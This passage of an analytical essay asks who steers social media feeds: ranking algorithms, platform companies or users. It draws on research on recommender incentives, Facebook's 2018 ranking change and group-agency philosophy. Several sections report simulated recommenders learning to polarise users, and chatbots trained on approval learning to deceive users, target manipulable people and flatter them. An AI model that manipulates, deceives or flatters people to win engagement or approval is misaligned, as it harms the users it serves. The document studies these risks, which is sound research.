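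Burr and colleagues are also concerned about what software learns from clicks. In 2012 Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini collected pairs of news stories that had appeared on the same day in the same outlet's "Top Stories", one popular and one less so. They trained a program to tell which was more popular from the headlines and short descriptions. When they used its model of BBC readers to rank 33 news outlets, three tabloids, the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun, came out above the BBC, even though these readers had gone to the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that such software learns what people cannot resist, which may differ from what they want. A milder explanation is that people enjoy an occasional light story on a serious site but would not want a whole site of them. Either way, clicks are a poor guide to which site a person would choose.

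### Whether predictable users are worth more

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known argument about second-order effects. An algorithm that maximises clicks can learn what a person likes, but it can also get more clicks by changing her so that her clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm might push people towards the extremes even if it has no representation of politics.

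The ranking algorithm gets more clicks when a person's tastes are concentrated on something it can supply. Predictability alone is of little use to it, since someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. Suppose a woman clicks on half of the political posts she sees and half of the sports posts. Any mix of the two gets a click half the time. If her tastes shift so that she clicks on 90% of political posts and 10% of sports posts, her average across the two topics is still 50%, but a feed that shows her only politics now gets a click 90% of the time.

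One objection is that predicting what people do inside an app is worth little to a company that sells advertising. Advertisers want to know what people will do elsewhere, such as buy a tent. If a feed made everyone behave alike while scrolling, their scrolling would reveal less about who wants a tent, so the company might do better to keep its users different. This is a good objection to the claim that platforms make people uniform, but a weaker one to Russell's argument, because each user's tastes can be concentrated on something different. A feed could turn one user towards politics and another towards camping, and the advertiser would still know which of them to approach.

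### Reward, horizon and a hidden variable

Engineers who want software to take later effects into account often use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. They describe the task as a Markov decision process. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out the usual version for a feed:

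- The state is a record of how the user has responded to recent recommendations.
- An action is the choice of one or more items to show.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
- The reward is a number that depends on engagement, such as 1 for a click.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

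The program looks for a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each state, that makes this sum as large as possible on average:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. If γ is 0, only the next reaction matters. As γ approaches 1, reactions weeks away count almost as much as the next one.

How far ahead a ranking program plans can change which content it picks. In an invented example, a man watches varied videos for 10 minutes a day. If he is shown only one kind of video, he watches for 8 minutes a day for the first five days, then for 14 minutes a day once his tastes have shifted. Over 30 days, varied content totals 30 × 10 = 300 minutes, and narrow content totals 5 × 8 + 25 × 14 = 390. A program that maximizes viewing time over one day therefore picks varied content, while one that maximizes it over 30 days picks narrow content.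 Varied content is still ahead after seven days, by 70 minutes to 68, but narrow content leads by 82 to 80 after eight.

A discount factor γ has the same effect as a fixed horizon. If the daily totals continue indefinitely, varied content is worth 10 ÷ (1 − γ) and narrow content is worth (8 + 6γ⁵) ÷ (1 − γ). Narrow content is worth more when 6γ⁵ is more than 2, or when γ is above about 0.80.

The program in this example records minutes of viewing, and nothing in its code refers to users' tastes. With enough experience, it can still find that users watch for longer after a week of narrow content.

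*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a general way to spot such cases. It represents a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if it could gain reward by controlling that variable. Such an incentive is possible when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through the variable to its reward. In the invented case, the path runs from today's videos through the man's tastes to next week's minutes.

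Engineers cannot remove users' tastes from this path by leaving them out of the software's records. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on the next article, which is about national politics. Her interest therefore affects the reward even though the system does not record it.

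A path in the diagram shows that a program could learn to steer people, but not that it has. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a test that compares the policy the program learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. If the two differ in any state, the program exploits its influence on the user. In the invented case, if tastes never shifted, narrow content would earn 8 minutes a day forever, and the 30-day program would choose varied content. It actually chooses narrow content, so it fails the test.

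*Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a similar comparison to identify agents. It counts a recommender as influencing a person in a goal-directed way if the recommender adapts its behaviour to changes in how its recommendations affect her. This is a stricter test than beating chance at producing engagement. A feed that happened to shift people's tastes in a profitable direction would beat chance, but it would count as aiming at the shift only if it would have behaved differently had the shift not occurred.

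### Simulated users, 2020 to 2022

Researchers then tested whether learning programs find such strategies in practice. All of the users in these experiments were simulated.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a program that ignores the future could still learn to change its users. They began with a simple game in which the program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earned half a point more immediately but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. A program that ignores the future (γ = 0) should always defect, and ordinary learning programs almost always did.

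The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many copies of a program in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to the new copies' settings. Programs that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and were copied. With large populations, programs that did not account for the future often ended up cooperating, as if they had planned ahead.

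Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news feed whose software learned to predict which article a user would click. They assumed that seeing an article at the top increased a user's interest in its topic, and that users came back more often when the top article interested them. The outer loop made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and changed the mix of users sooner. Only programs that were right more than 60% of the time showed this extra drift.

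The result makes the distinction between predicting and sorting less clear. Training a model for accuracy does not directly reward it for getting likes rather than boring people. But accuracy also rises when people who are hard to predict leave or change, and an outer training loop can select models that cause this.

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their program a longer horizon from the start. It recommended 30 political posts to each user, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it earned a point for each click. A "strong left" user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on any other. Each right-wing post the program showed this user raised the chance of a click on left-wing posts, up to 0.75. The researchers based this rule on field evidence that opposing views can polarise people.

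By a rough calculation, starting with right-wing posts could bring more clicks in total. Thirty left-wing posts at the original rate would bring 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts were enough to take this user to the limit, those eight would bring only 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 clicks, but the remaining 22 posts would bring 22 × 0.75 = 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The program learned a strategy of this kind. For roughly the first quarter of the session it tried centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed left-wing users mainly right-wing posts, and in the second half it gave them the left-wing posts they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists centrist posts, because it could not gain by polarising them in the simulation. The program also used the strategy on types of user that were not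 in its training.

A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy when others got almost as many clicks. The result also suggests that a company in this simulated world could have banned deliberate polarisation without losing many clicks. However, the comparison is imperfect because random recommendations include some opposing posts and so polarise users a little by accident.

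In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) modeled users' tastes as directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. They made choices less random for users whose tastes were near either of two other directions, so a feed could earn more engagement from those users. A program that optimized for long-term engagement shifted users' tastes a long way and gathered them in one region. A program that optimized for short-term engagement shifted them in the same direction, but less.

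The long-horizon program scored 7.49 for engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71. When the researchers scored the items users had chosen against those users' initial tastes, the long-horizon program got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The long-horizon program's users were more engaged, but with items they would not have cared for at the start.

In each simulation, the researchers assumed that content changes people and that some of those changes increase the program's reward. Carroll and colleagues say openly that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon program would act on its incentive to change people. The simulations show that ordinary learning methods can find a way to increase reward by changing people, if one exists. Field experiments have to test whether one exists for real people and how much it would increase the reward.

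Designers could also make changing users the algorithm's goal. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) set out to show that this was feasible by rewarding simulated recommenders for shifting users' political beliefs. One agent was meant to polarise users and another to depolarise them. Sparr did not claim that any platform was doing this.

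### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to give the program a short horizon, but this was unreliable in simulations. An outer loop can restore the incentive to change users, and Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted program shifted tastes anyway. Krueger and colleagues tried to counter the outer loop's effect with "context swapping", which moves each program to a different group of users at every step, so that any benefit from changing users goes to another program. This greatly reduced the problem in their simple games but did not work well in their simulated news feed.

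*Agent Incentives* keeps the long horizon but rewards the program for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of the clicks she actually makes. In the invented case, narrow content would earn 8 minutes on each of the 30 days, because the man originally watched it for that long. Varied content would then win, with 300 minutes to 240.

It is hard to build a model that separates the original user from the one the feed has changed. *Discovering Agents* notes that engineers commonly build such models by predicting clicks from past user data. Such a model can absorb the effects of recommendations, so that its predicted clicks depend on how people react to them and the incentive to change users returns. A model that never changes misses changes in the user that the feed did not cause. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics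 on her own but whose feed keeps showing her almost none.

Carroll and colleagues instead penalise a program for moving users away from changes that the designers consider safe. Their two baselines were users' initial tastes and the tastes users would have developed with a random feed. In their simulation, the penalty raised the long-horizon program's score, measured by users' initial tastes, from −0.08 to 6.21. It also lowered the program's engagement score by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the 5.71 of the short-sighted program without a penalty. The researchers describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. When they trained the program on a learned model of users, as a real company would have to, the loss was about 14%.

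A random feed is also an odd standard of what is natural, and some people are glad that a feed has changed them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that none of these remedies involves asking users which changes they would welcome. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A system that kept his tastes fixed would protect a preference he wants to lose. Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders learn people's preferences about their own preferences, and ask permission before showing them something likely to change what they like. They concede that a recommender could get around this by changing the higher-level preferences too.

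A further problem is that behaviour shapes preferences as well as being guided by them, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. A feed that directly affects only what someone watches tonight may still change what she likes next month.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Later experiments replaced the feed with a language model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. Some learned to encourage harmful habits in conversations that resembled therapy, or to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. Even when only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Adding safety examples to the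 training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

These chatbots could write a different message for each person, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans's program could only choose among three sources. The results are therefore more relevant to feeds that generate content than to feeds that only rank what people have posted.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to social media. It trained language models to write posts that simulated readers would prefer to a competitor's. Engagement rose by 7.5%, and disinformation in the posts rose by 188.6%. The models played the role of people who post, so the experiment is better evidence of what a feed rewards than of what a ranking system does.

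In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. In its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a small A/B test before the launch, users had seemed to like the new version. The episode supports the claim that software trained on approval learns to please, but it gives no evidence that the software changed what its users wanted.

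### How far deployed systems fit

Most of the ranking methods that platforms disclose appear to focus on immediate reactions. X's published code, for example, predicts fifteen reactions to a post and adds up the predictions. Some companies have gone further, and Carroll and colleagues mention work on reinforcement learning at YouTube and Meta.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019), by Chen and colleagues at Google, describes a YouTube system that chose from millions of videos and learned from rewards added up over four to ten hours. Kevin Roose reported in *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (New York Times, 2019) that Chen told a conference the system was YouTube's most successful launch in two years and had raised views by nearly 1%. That time window is long enough for the system to learn that one video leads to another in the same evening, but too short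 to credit a shift in taste that brings rewards only after a week. In the invented case, such a system would choose varied content.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has used a longer horizon. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023), Cai and colleagues describe a program that learns to shorten the time between a user's visits over many sessions. Its actions are the weights in the ranking formula. In the invented example of the two posts, an employee decided that a comment was worth 15 likes, but at Kuaishou software sets such weights and adjusts them to the user. The company reported that retention and daily use rose, and put the system into full operation.

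Kuaishou's program therefore meets the formal conditions for an incentive to change people's tastes, provided that those tastes affect how soon people return. The rise in retention doesn't show that the program changes tastes, because people also come back sooner when an app gets better at finding what they already like, which Burr and colleagues would call trading. To tell the two apart, researchers would need the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans describe, with a world in which recommendations don't change preferences, and no company can run that experiment. When Carroll and colleagues published their simulations in 2022, they noted that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

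### A/B tests as an outer loop

A platform could favour steering users even if each of its models predicted only a user's next reaction, because its staff repeatedly run A/B tests and keep whichever version does better. This resembles the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues describe, in which selection among short-sighted programs produced far-sighted behaviour. Burr and colleagues also list A/B testing as one way an artificial agent can acquire its model of the world.

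Suppose two short-sighted models differ by accident, and one shows varied content while the other shows narrow content, with the same daily minutes as before. If staff read the results after five days, varied content wins by 50 minutes to 40. If they wait 14 days, narrow content wins by 166 to 140. The length of the test acts as the horizon, even though neither model is optimizing for the second week.

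The parallel depends on how the company assigns users. In an ordinary A/B test each person stays with one version, so if that version changes their tastes, the benefit shows up in that version's results. If the company reassigned people at random every day, much of the benefit would show up in the other version's results, as in context swapping. But the company would have no way to measure slow effects, including harmful ones.

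Selection of this kind is probably weak. Most tests are too short to detect slow changes in taste, and Krueger and colleagues' loop replaced a fifth of its programs at a time, which is much harsher selection than engineers apply to ranking systems. But a large platform runs many tests over the years, and small biases in the same direction can add up. No one seems to have published a study that looks for the effect in a company's records.

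If the effect exists, it is a problem for the view that the ranking algorithm is the agent. By the standard of *Discovering Agents*, the goal belongs to whatever adapts to the way recommendations change people. Here that would be the process that tests and replaces models, since no single model accounts for how its recommendations affect people the following week. The company's staff decide how long each test runs, what it measures and whether to accept the result.

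## The view that the company is the agent and the algorithm its instrument

On this view, the people who run the company's A/B tests are the agents. They choose the objective, read the results and keep the changes that make money, and the ranking system applies their choice to more posts than they could read. Saying that the algorithm "wants" people to keep scrolling is then like saying that a slot machine wants coins, and it draws attention away from the people who chose the objective.

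Talking about the algorithm as the agent can suit a company. For *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) asked Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering at Facebook, about a ranking change that had promoted angry posts. He replied that people find ways to exploit any optimisation and that a team was working to limit the damage, but he did not mention who had chosen what to optimise.

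On this view, the company is the agent even though nobody there picks the posts and staff often cannot predict which ones the system will pick. A hunter is likewise still hunting when the dog finds its own way to the bird. Defenders of the view can therefore accept that the software is an agent in the broad sense. They claim only that its goal comes from people, who can replace that goal with another.

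### Behaviour as raw material

Shoshana Zuboff, of Harvard Business School, gave the best-known account of what companies do with their users in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that firms such as Google and Facebook treat human experience as a free raw material, which they take from their users and turn into data about behaviour. They use some of the data to improve their services. The rest, which she calls "behavioural surplus", goes into systems that predict what people will do, and the firms sell these predictions to their customers, the advertisers. Zuboff argues that firms predict behaviour best when they can also influence it, so competition pushes them from watching people towards steering them.

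Critics object that Zuboff overstates how well companies can control behaviour. In *Who is the algorithm?*, the sociologist Savolainen (2023) places Zuboff among writers who describe platforms as powerful structures that work as intended. Savolainen compares an algorithm that saves energy in a data centre with one that decides which posts to promote. Engineers can model the whole data centre and measure the result. Platform users, however, notice what the platform rewards and change their behaviour, so the second algorithm's results are much harder to predict.

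Facebook's experience supports the objection, because the company could not produce behaviour at will. Comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts about their own lives for years. According to Hagey and Horwitz, a data scientist recalled in 2020 that teams had studied the fall and "never really figured out why metrics declined".

The objection doesn't show that users are the company's equals, however. Savolainen thinks users help shape what a platform becomes but have little control over how it turns their behaviour into data or what the system optimises. Zuboff could therefore be right that the company controls the algorithm, even if she is wrong about how well it works.

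### Why a group may need a view of its own

The philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List argue that "the company decided" is sometimes more than shorthand for what certain managers decided, because a well-organised group can hold a view that most of its members reject. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) uses the example of a court with three judges. By law, the defendant is liable only if he caused the harm and had a duty of care towards the victim.

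| | Caused the harm? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not. Two of the three judges say that the defendant caused the harm, and two say that he had a duty of care. Those two conditions together make him liable, yet two judges say that he is not liable. He therefore wins if the court votes only on liability, but loses if it votes on the two conditions and derives the verdict from them.

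A group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the purchase. But each point has the support of two of the three, so if they vote on the points separately, the group will conclude that it should buy the equipment.

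The same thing can happen over months. Suppose three managers at a platform decide by majority vote in January that reshares spread false stories, and in March that the company will cut the weight of anything that spreads false stories. Manager A accepted the finding but opposed the policy, B rejected the finding but supported the policy, and C supported both. In June someone proposes cutting the weight of reshares, and A and B vote against it. The company must now either contradict its earlier decisions or do something most of its managers oppose.

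Pettit says that groups which choose consistency "collectivize reason". He counts them as having minds of their own, though not a collective consciousness. A company has to keep its commitments to shareholders, regulators and staff consistent, so it has some reason to choose consistency.

Critics reply that explanations in terms of a group mind can hide what individuals are doing. Suppose judge A knows that the court will vote on the two conditions, and she wants the defendant to go free. She can vote that he did not cause the harm, even though she believes he did. That condition then fails by two votes to one, and the court adopts a finding that two of its three judges privately reject. Anyone who explained the result by the court's beliefs would miss her tactic. Still, the tactic works only because the procedure binds the court to what follows from its votes, so a full explanation has to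 mention both the tactic and the procedure.

The voting example shows that a company's view can differ from its managers' views. How often this happens depends on how the company makes decisions. If one person can overrule everyone else, the company's view on a disputed question may be that person's view.

### Group agents compared with AI systems

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A company can meet all three through its research reports, its targets and its power to change its products.

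List also gives a reason to take such talk literally. Economists explain firms, and some political scientists explain states, by treating them as rational actors. He argues that if we cannot explain what an entity does without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one. He excludes the pedestrians on a street, since treating them as a single agent explains nothing. He also excludes workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

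List then suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. Both kinds of system combine information from many sources, and both need some consistency to function well. But a company cannot act unless some of its members do, whereas an electronic AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. List compares the makers of a sufficiently autonomous system to the parents of an adult, who helped to make their child but are not the ones acting when the child acts. He thinks some weaker systems are better seen as advanced tools.

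This weakens the company view's claim that the algorithm is an instrument. If a ranking system is autonomous enough, both it and the company are agents, and the company is more like an employer than a person using a tool. List does not say whether a feed is autonomous enough. A feed operates in an uncontrolled environment, which counts towards autonomy, but the company's staff can give it a new objective overnight, which counts against it.

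List's account also helps decide whether users are members of the company or material it uses. He argues that people share responsibility for what a group agent does only if they carry out its decisions knowingly, authorise them, or design the organisation. Someone who watches a video does none of these. Pettit distinguishes groups with a shared purpose from networks whose members merely affect one another's behaviour, and he counts internet chat groups as networks. Most users of a platform are also members of a network in this sense.

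However, List allows that some members may contribute to a group's actions without knowing it, so a defender of the whole-network view could still count users as unwitting members. But then knowing who the members are would not help much in identifying who decides. Calling users "material" is not quite right either, since the company processes records of their behaviour, and the users themselves can leave or complain. Reddit's volunteer moderators are harder to classify, since they look rather like unpaid staff and the company can dismiss them.

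### Facebook's 2018 change

The best evidence about how a company steers a feed comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed to US regulators and Congress. They concern a change to the News Feed in early 2018. Haugen was a critic of the company, and staff whose job was to look for harm wrote many of the documents, so they probably overrepresent dissent.

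In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), Facebook's head of News Feed, announced that the feed would give priority to posts that led to conversations and meaningful interactions between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. In internal memos and training videos, staff also gave a reason that the company publicised less. Comments and reshares were falling, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

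The new measure was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and staff had little more than a month to choose its weights. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how they did it. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to estimate how many more posts people would then write. The weights for the first half of 2018 were:

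- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for a reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", or for a reshare with no added text
- 15 points for a reply to an event invitation (Hagey and Horwitz give 30)
- 30 points for a "significant" comment, message or reshare, which meant at least five or so different words or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video

The company could then multiply the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

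The method mixed what people found meaningful with what would make them post more. Many survey respondents put little value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare with a few words added still counted as much as a long comment from the same person.

The multipliers favoured friends, but a stranger's significant comment still earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes from close friends if those counted in full. Hostile comments earned as many points as friendly ones of the same length. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of his own company's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments were long enough to count as significant and came from strangers,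 they would have earned 144,000 points.

In the summer of 2018 Facebook's researchers repeatedly surveyed users, many of whom said that their feeds had got worse. In November a researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and domains got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. Political parties in several European countries told Facebook that they had to attack their opponents more to be seen. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change.

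Publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%, and a party that runs a nasty campaign would rather blame someone else for it. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. The reports are therefore better evidence that the formula rewarded hostile posts than of how much nastier it made politics.

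The change mostly succeeded by the company's own standards. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 research note according to which people spent more time on their News Feeds. Both could be true, since the News Feed is only part of Facebook.

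Events in India show that Facebook put daily use ahead of conversation between friends. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Facebook users on Android phones there. They proposed relying less on MSI and recommending more video, and by the end of September the company had a "more balanced strategy" in 11 countries. If its main aim had been conversation between friends, a fall in daily use would not have been a reason to show people more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer helped increase visits.

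### What managers changed and declined to change

Some of the researchers' proposals concerned "downstream MSI". This part of the formula raised a post in someone's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made this change in the spring of 2020.

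Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". More than a year later, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

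Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook's data scientists found "angry" reactions far more often on posts containing misinformation or abuse. Nieman Lab (2021) cites an earlier report that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages, with Fox News drawing nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher. In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction from five likes to four. In 2019 staff proposed weighting angry reactions less than others, but managers rejected a worldwide version at the last minute. One employee explained that "the voice of caution" had won because the company preferred not to distinguish between emotions. In 2020 the company cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

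After the final cut, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not change, probably because angry reactions were so rare compared with likes. According to a 2020 document, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have produced only about 2.1 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes.

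The two cases bear differently on the company view. Zuckerberg protected engagement when he refused to extend the downstream change, as a program built to maximise engagement would have done. The delay over "angry" had little to do with engagement. Managers worried about treating emotions differently, and in July 2020 staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. No ranking model takes these concerns into account. To explain why the weight was 4 in one year and 0 in another, we have to describe what people at the company believed and feared.

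But choosing the numbers did not give managers full control over the feed. When Facebook judged a post to be harmful, it could halve the post's score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, so even after their scores were halved they could stay at the top of the feed. James Barnes, a former employee, said that Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had grown too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

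### The 2020 election measures

Before the November 2020 US presidential election, Facebook prepared emergency measures that staff called "break the glass". One of them used "news ecosystem quality", a secret score for the quality of news publishers that normally had a small role in ranking. Several days after the election, with votes still being counted and false claims of fraud spreading, Zuckerberg agreed to give the score more weight. Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources* reports that traffic to CNN, NPR and the New York Times rose.

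In December the company reversed the change. *Facebook Election Backsliding*, a dossier by the campaign group Accountable Tech, quotes a New York Times report that some employees asked at a meeting whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. A spokesman said the measure had always been temporary.

Facebook turned other measures on and off in the same way. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*, it had been demoting posts that contained key phrases about voter fraud. It stopped on 30 November, started again after a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and stopped again at the end of that month. Merrill and Oremus report that after the attack Facebook also capped the weight of live video at 60. The weight had gone as high as 600 because the company wanted people to make more live videos.

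Facebook's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) defends these decisions by pointing out that many of the measures stayed in place for more than a month after news organisations called the election. It blames the attack on those who broke the law and those who incited them. Facebook may be right about the attack, and none of this evidence shows that a different feed would have prevented it.

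The episode is strong evidence for the company view on the narrower question of who controls the feed. Managers changed what Americans saw within days, reversed the change, and then partly restored it, while the users and most of the software stayed the same. The employees who preferred the calmer feed could ask for it but had no power to keep it. It remains unexplained why the company treated the calmer feed as the exception.

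### Whether the company is itself driven

One answer is that managers have less choice than they seem to. In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as very old, slow AIs, built of rules and people instead of circuits. The writer Ted Chiang's essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, published the same year, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology companies already behaved like this, pursuing growth without asking whether it was worth what it destroyed. Their employees could ask, but their jobs do not require them to.

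In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, the economist Brad DeLong extends the idea of slow AI to markets, bureaucracies, professions and even ideologies. He thinks modern societies need these systems, but that they can also crush the people caught in them. Applied this broadly, though, the idea no longer singles out the company as the agent. If the market that puts pressure on Facebook is also a slow AI, then the market may be what drives the feed.

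In the draft notes *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?*, Slee (2023) prefers to compare a corporation to an ant colony. The corporation acts through people but uses them as assets, and it continues as they come and go. He writes that most chief executives work within narrow limits and that rival groups inside a large firm share power. On this view, a platform company uses its managers as much as its users. Slee does not think a corporation has values or a point of view.

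Slee's description fits Zuckerberg poorly. His shares carry ten votes each and give him a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot dismiss him if the company earns too little. Nobody could have overruled him when he changed the product teams' goal in 2018, or when he refused a wider change to downstream MSI in 2020. The description better suits an ordinary chief executive, who might lose his job for choosing a less engaging feed.

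Zuckerberg's freedom to choose differently does not show that he often did. Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero did not reduce activity. The refusal over downstream MSI came with an explicit condition that engagement must not suffer much. In 2018 he accepted that people would spend less time on Facebook, but he was trying to stop them from leaving. A believer in slow AI could seriously criticize Zuckerberg for having the power to stop the machine and choosing to run it, but would then be conceding that a person is in charge.

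Internal dissent also counts against the comparison with a single-minded machine, though less than it might seem to. Facebook employees asked whether the goal was worth pursuing, which Chiang says companies cannot do. One compared the feed to fast food, whose short-term value does not justify its long-term harm. On List's account, a group can still be an agent when its members dissent in this way. The dissent took more than a year to change the weight of the angry reaction, and it did not preserve the calmer feed of 2020.

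Governments and politicians give companies goals that engagement formulas do not include. After the hoaxes of the 2016 election, Meta promised lawmakers around the world that it would improve the quality of information on its platforms. It trained software to detect probable falsehoods so that they would spread less. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that the company later turned this system off in the United States. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, even if people use it less. Such a law limits what a company may pursue but does not change what it would prefer.

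## The view that users are the agents and the platform is their tool or meeting place

On the sceptical view, the people who post, watch and reply are the agents, and the platform is a tool they use, like a telephone, or a meeting place, like a town square. A company can choose what its feed promotes, but it can't make anyone open the app.

Suppose a man opens Facebook to find out whether the road to his daughter's school has flooded. He finds a neighbour's photograph, thanks her, watches two videos about boats and closes the app. He can give a reason for each step, and he gets the information he wanted and some amusement. If the app had bored him, he could have gone elsewhere, as millions did when they left Myspace for Facebook, or Digg for Reddit after Digg's unpopular redesign in 2010. Facebook's staff changed the News Feed in 2018 partly because they feared people would leave.

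Sceptics can accept that ranking software is an agent in the broad sense, since a thermostat is one too. They claim that calling it an agent doesn't help explain the man's evening, because his own reasons already do. Saying that Facebook "wanted" him to stay is a figure of speech, like saying that the market "punished" a company. Sceptics also think such language does harm, because it moves responsibility away from people. When European parties complained that Facebook's 2018 change had made them attack their opponents more, a sceptic would answer that the parties wrote the attacks.

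If this view is right, what people watch should depend mainly on what they already want, and taking the recommendations away should change little.

### What YouTube's recommendations add

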